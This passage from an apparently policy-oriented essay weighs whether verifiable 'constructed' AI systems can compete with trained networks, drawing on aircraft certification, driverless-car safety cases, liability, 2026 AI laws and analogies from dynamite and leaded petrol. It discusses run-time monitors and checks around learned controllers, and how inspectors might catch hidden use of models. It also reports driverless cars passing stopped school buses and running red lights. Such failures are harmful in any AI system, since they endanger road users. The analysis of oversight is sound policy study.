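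This makes it harder to say how cheap AI labour affects the competition between constructed and learned systems. Suppose the water company's constructed system used to improve by 10% a year and its learned rival by 25%, and AI agents add 15 percentage points to both rates. The constructed system now improves as fast as the learned one did before. But by year 2 it saves £14.1 million, while the learned system saves £19.6 million. With the £1 million in extra costs, the guarantee would have to be worth £6.5 million to justify keeping the constructed system, and the company still values the guarantee at £4 million. So the company switches to the learned system in year 2, as it would have without the agents.

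Construction becomes more competitive with training only if agents speed it up more than they speed up training. They might, since people were the main bottleneck in construction, while training already ran mostly on computers. The control and planning results fit that idea, but the image results don't, at least when there is enough computing power to train a network.

Weng proposes dividing the work in a robot between small trained networks, which would identify objects and estimate where they are, and agent-written code, which would handle the rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes. The code would take named quantities as input, and agents have done best with inputs of this kind. Reviewers could read the code, and an agent could prove that it respects some of the safety limits. But if the network fails to detect a cyclist, the code will act as though no cyclist is there.

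## Could rules, liability or buyers make guarantees pay?

A regulator can override the adoption condition by banning systems that have no guarantee. The water company then can't use its learned controller, so it chooses the constructed one every year. But the cost of obeying the ban grows with the performance gap. In year 4 the company gives up £12.2 million, so it has that much to gain from lobbying for a weaker rule.

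### Aircraft software

Aviation has enforced something like this ban for decades. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by what would happen if they failed, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains. The levels run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for those that don't affect safety. The higher the level, the more evidence the developer has to produce.

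Much of that evidence consists of links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose a requirement says that an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An engineer can point to the line of code that does this:

if height < 500 and gear is up, sound the alarm

At level A, the tests must also show that each condition matters. Three are enough here:

| Height | Landing gear | Alarm |
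|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | Up | Sounds |
| 400 feet | Down | Silent |
| 1,000 feet | Up | Silent |

The first two tests differ only in the gear, and the first and third only in the height. The links also run from code back to requirements, so the developer has to justify or delete any line of code that isn't linked to a requirement.

Neither check works on a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every unit in a network contributes to every answer, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and prove almost nothing. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement either. The US Federal Aviation Administration writes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that the links between requirements and design "are broken" when a system learns its task. Even the HOG person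 detector, whose formula is traceable, would have trouble here because its 3,780 weights are trained.

Regulators have started to accept other evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by writing general standards. It asks developers to document their training data, test the network on independent data, show that the network copes with small disturbances, and freeze it before flight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and would not accept any in components at levels A or B.

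The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small neural network in place of a slow algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is only level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, though this is not an approval to sell the product.

PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots about gliders, birds and other traffic, is a harder test. Its maker, Daedalean, applied to both regulators. By October 2025, PilotEye had passed two of four audits, and no regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation, according to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said its networks have millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace how each affects the output.

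The rules are moving slowly. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had yet to publish its responses (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The industry's joint standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), was scheduled for June 2026. Its first version covers only levels C and D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its drafters could not agree on guidance for A and B.

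Certification has kept trained networks out of the most critical aircraft software for well over a decade after AlexNet. Airlines give up little by waiting because ordinary autopilots already work well. The rules are most awkward for jobs like PilotEye's, where nobody knows how to write the program. Regulators aren't insisting on readable code, and EASA (2026) has extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present.

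Designed code may still be used as a backup. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government-archived research report, assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simpler one if the aircraft nears a limit. A manufacturer can then certify the monitor and the backup by traditional methods.

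### Driverless cars

Cars are a closer match to the vision story, because a driverless car has to recognise cyclists and children, and every leading company uses trained networks to do it. Yet a company also has to convince somebody that the car is safe, and test driving is a slow way to do that. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out how slow. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it must drive without a death for

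n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

A large software update could make much of that evidence out of date.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed to prove part of the case instead. In 2017 its researchers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for distances, merging and right of way. A car following another must stay at least this far behind:

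d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its response time t, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front may brake as hard as B.

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40 metres. Other drivers will keep cutting into a gap that long. If the designers assume that their car always brakes at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. Like the delivery cart's proof, this one fails if the road is too slippery for the assumed braking, and it doesn't cover a cyclist the network has missed.

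Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had also argued in 2016 that when a system must be extremely accurate, training its parts separately can, in at least some cases, require exponentially fewer examples than training it end to end. Supporters of end-to-end driving reply, much as critics of HOG did, that separate stages lose information. If the vision stage passes on only a list of boxes and speeds, the planner gets no information about whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone.

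| Company | What training sets | What people specify separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Perception and much of the planning | Distance and right-of-way rules that limit the plan |
| Waymo | Perception, prediction and proposed paths | Named intermediate outputs, such as objects and lanes, and a separate check on each path |
| Tesla | Nearly everything from camera to steering, since 2024 | Little that Tesla has described publicly |
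| Wayve | A single model from sensors to driving | Whatever checks the carmaker adds |

Tesla's 2024 change replaced more than 300,000 lines of driving code, according to Elon Musk. Waymo has moved in the same direction but kept its checks. In December 2025 it described a system with one large model at its centre and a separate layer on the car that verifies the paths the model generates. Nissan plans to combine Wayve's model with its own lidar-based collision-avoidance system.

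Waymo has by far the best evidence of safety. A 2025 study, mostly by its own staff, found that over 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. That is too few miles to say much about deaths. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Tesla only began offering some rides in Austin without an employee in the car in January 2026. Most of its published crash figures come from cars with a driver supervising, so they aren't comparable with Waymo's.

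This doesn't show that layered systems are safer than end-to-end ones, because Waymo also uses lidar, detailed maps and a limited service area, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo's layers also haven't stopped its cars from breaking a well-known rule that can be written in one sentence. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing.

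Regulators mostly specify how a car should behave and what evidence its maker must supply. A UN regulation for automated lane keeping sets minimum following distances, such as 26.7 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard based on "careful and competent human drivers". A draft UN regulation that a working party approved in January 2026 requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal safety agency investigates afterwards. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driving software had run red lights.

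None of these rules requires a readable planner. Learned perception has replaced hand-engineered perception in driving, as it did on PASCAL, and the designed parts that remain are mostly checks. Mobileye and Waymo chose to keep their checks, but a manufacturer with a good enough safety case could leave them out.

### Paying for accidents

Liability can make a guarantee valuable even without a regulator. If the learned controller has a 2% chance each year of bursting a main and causing £200 million of damage, a company that has to pay for the damage should value a proof that this won't happen at £4 million a year.

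But a company with £50 million and no insurance can lose at most £50 million, so the same proof saves it only £1 million. Its neighbours bear the other £3 million of expected damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most. If an AI system caused enough damage to bankrupt its developer, the developer would pay nothing extra if the damage were ten times worse. Compulsory insurance could help, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic.

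Courts impose large damages for smaller accidents. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system.

Insurers, however, can often manage without a proof. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Car crashes are common enough that a good record can replace a guarantee. A proof is worth more when accidents are too rare or too severe to wait for a record.

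### What AI laws require in 2026

Laws on the most capable AI models could demand a kind of evidence that trained networks can't supply, as DO-178C did, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't. It applies in full to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what commitments to put in it.

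New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and both take effect in January 2027. The Illinois law also requires outside audits. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

| Law | Plan for managing risk | Incident reports | Independent audit | Required way of building |
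|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework | Within 15 days | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework | Within 72 hours | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework | Required | Yearly from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks | Without undue delay | No, but the European Commission can evaluate a model | None |

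The EU Act comes closest to a rule about how AI is constructed in its section on high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Developers must design these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the people using them to interpret the output. A developer might satisfy this with good instructions and an explanation of each result, without making the network readable.

These laws may still slightly favour constructed AI because they exclude some of it. A program that people or agents write needs no training run of 10²⁶ operations, although the language model that helped write it might. The preamble to the EU Act also excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". A system whose rules came from an AI agent would presumably not qualify for this exclusion.

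That advantage is small. A California fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that the full requirements cover. A seller of a constructed system would gain much more if auditors started treating a proof as better evidence than a test. An auditor who only checks that a developer followed its own framework has no reason to prefer a proof.

### Dynamite and nitroglycerin

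Safer technologies have certainly displaced more dangerous ones. Dynamite is a useful example because it was weaker than the explosive it replaced.

Ascanio Sobrero, an Italian chemist, discovered nitroglycerin in 1847. It was far more powerful than gunpowder, but a knock could set it off. In 1864 an explosion at Alfred Nobel's works in Stockholm killed several people, including his younger brother. In April 1866 nitroglycerin destroyed a steamship in Panama and, two weeks later, a freight office in San Francisco. Governments began to restrict its transport.

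In 1867 Nobel patented dynamite, which was three parts nitroglycerin soaked into one part kieselguhr, a porous earth. The earth doesn't explode, so a miner needed about a third more dynamite by weight than pure nitroglycerin to release the same energy. But dynamite came as a solid stick that could survive a bumpy journey and stayed where the miner put it. Liquid nitroglycerin could leak into cracks in the rock and explode when somebody drilled there later. Nobel's companies sold 11 tonnes of dynamite in 1867 and more than 3,000 tonnes in 1874.

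So dynamite won, even though it was weaker, because it was more useful to most buyers. Nitroglycerin's buyers had borne its danger themselves. It killed their workers and closed shipping routes, soon enough after purchase that the cause was clear. Nitroglycerin survived where transport mattered less. The builders of the Hoosac railway tunnel in Massachusetts had it made beside the site and were still using it in the early 1870s. In 1875 Nobel invented blasting gelatin, which was safe to handle and stronger than dynamite, so buyers no longer had to choose between safety and strength.

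Dynamite also kept the dangerous ingredient. Nobel put nitroglycerin in a material that made it safer to handle, rather than replacing it with an explosive that people understood better. This is closer to putting a verified check around a learned controller than to building a constructed system.

Unleaded petrol is a better example of a safer product that offered buyers little. Lead was a cheap way to stop engines knocking, and most of the harm fell on other people, especially children. Motorists had no private reason to pay more for unleaded fuel, so governments had to intervene. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell drivers leaded petrol, stopped in 2021. Regulation eventually succeeded, but oil companies could remove the lead and still sell petrol that worked nearly as well.

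Advanced AI resembles dynamite if its failures quickly and visibly hurt the company using it, and leaded petrol if they mostly hurt others. In both earlier cases, the safer product won when it did almost the same job as the more dangerous one.

### Keeping an agreement

Where one country's rule would only send the work elsewhere, countries or developers could agree to use nothing but constructed systems. Each would still be tempted to cheat. Suppose a learned system earns a cheat an extra g pounds a year, the others take t years to notice, and the cheat loses L when the agreement collapses. Ignoring interest, cheating pays if

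g × t > L

If L is £30 billion and the gap is £10 billion a year, the agreement holds as long as inspectors catch cheats within three years. If the gap grows to £60 billion a year, inspectors must catch them within six months.

Adding members also makes the agreement more likely to fail, since any one of them can break it by cheating. If each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, the agreement has a 60% chance of surviving the year. At 10% each, its chance falls to 35%. Members might also cheat because they expect others to, as in Dalrymple's model of two rival developers. ARIA's doubts about timely consensus on gatekeepers are therefore a bad sign for this stricter agreement, whose members would have to give up much more.

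The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, shows what can help an agreement succeed. Manufacturers had substitutes that cost somewhat more but kept refrigerators cold, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. The following year, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

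Detection took about six years even though anyone can measure the gas. Inspectors might notice the power use of a data centre large enough to train a new model, but someone could copy an existing model onto a few disks and run it behind an interface that looks like ordinary software. An agreement that allowed learned systems but required checks around them would leave members less to gain by cheating, because a cheater would save only the cost of the checks. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the checks were still switched on.
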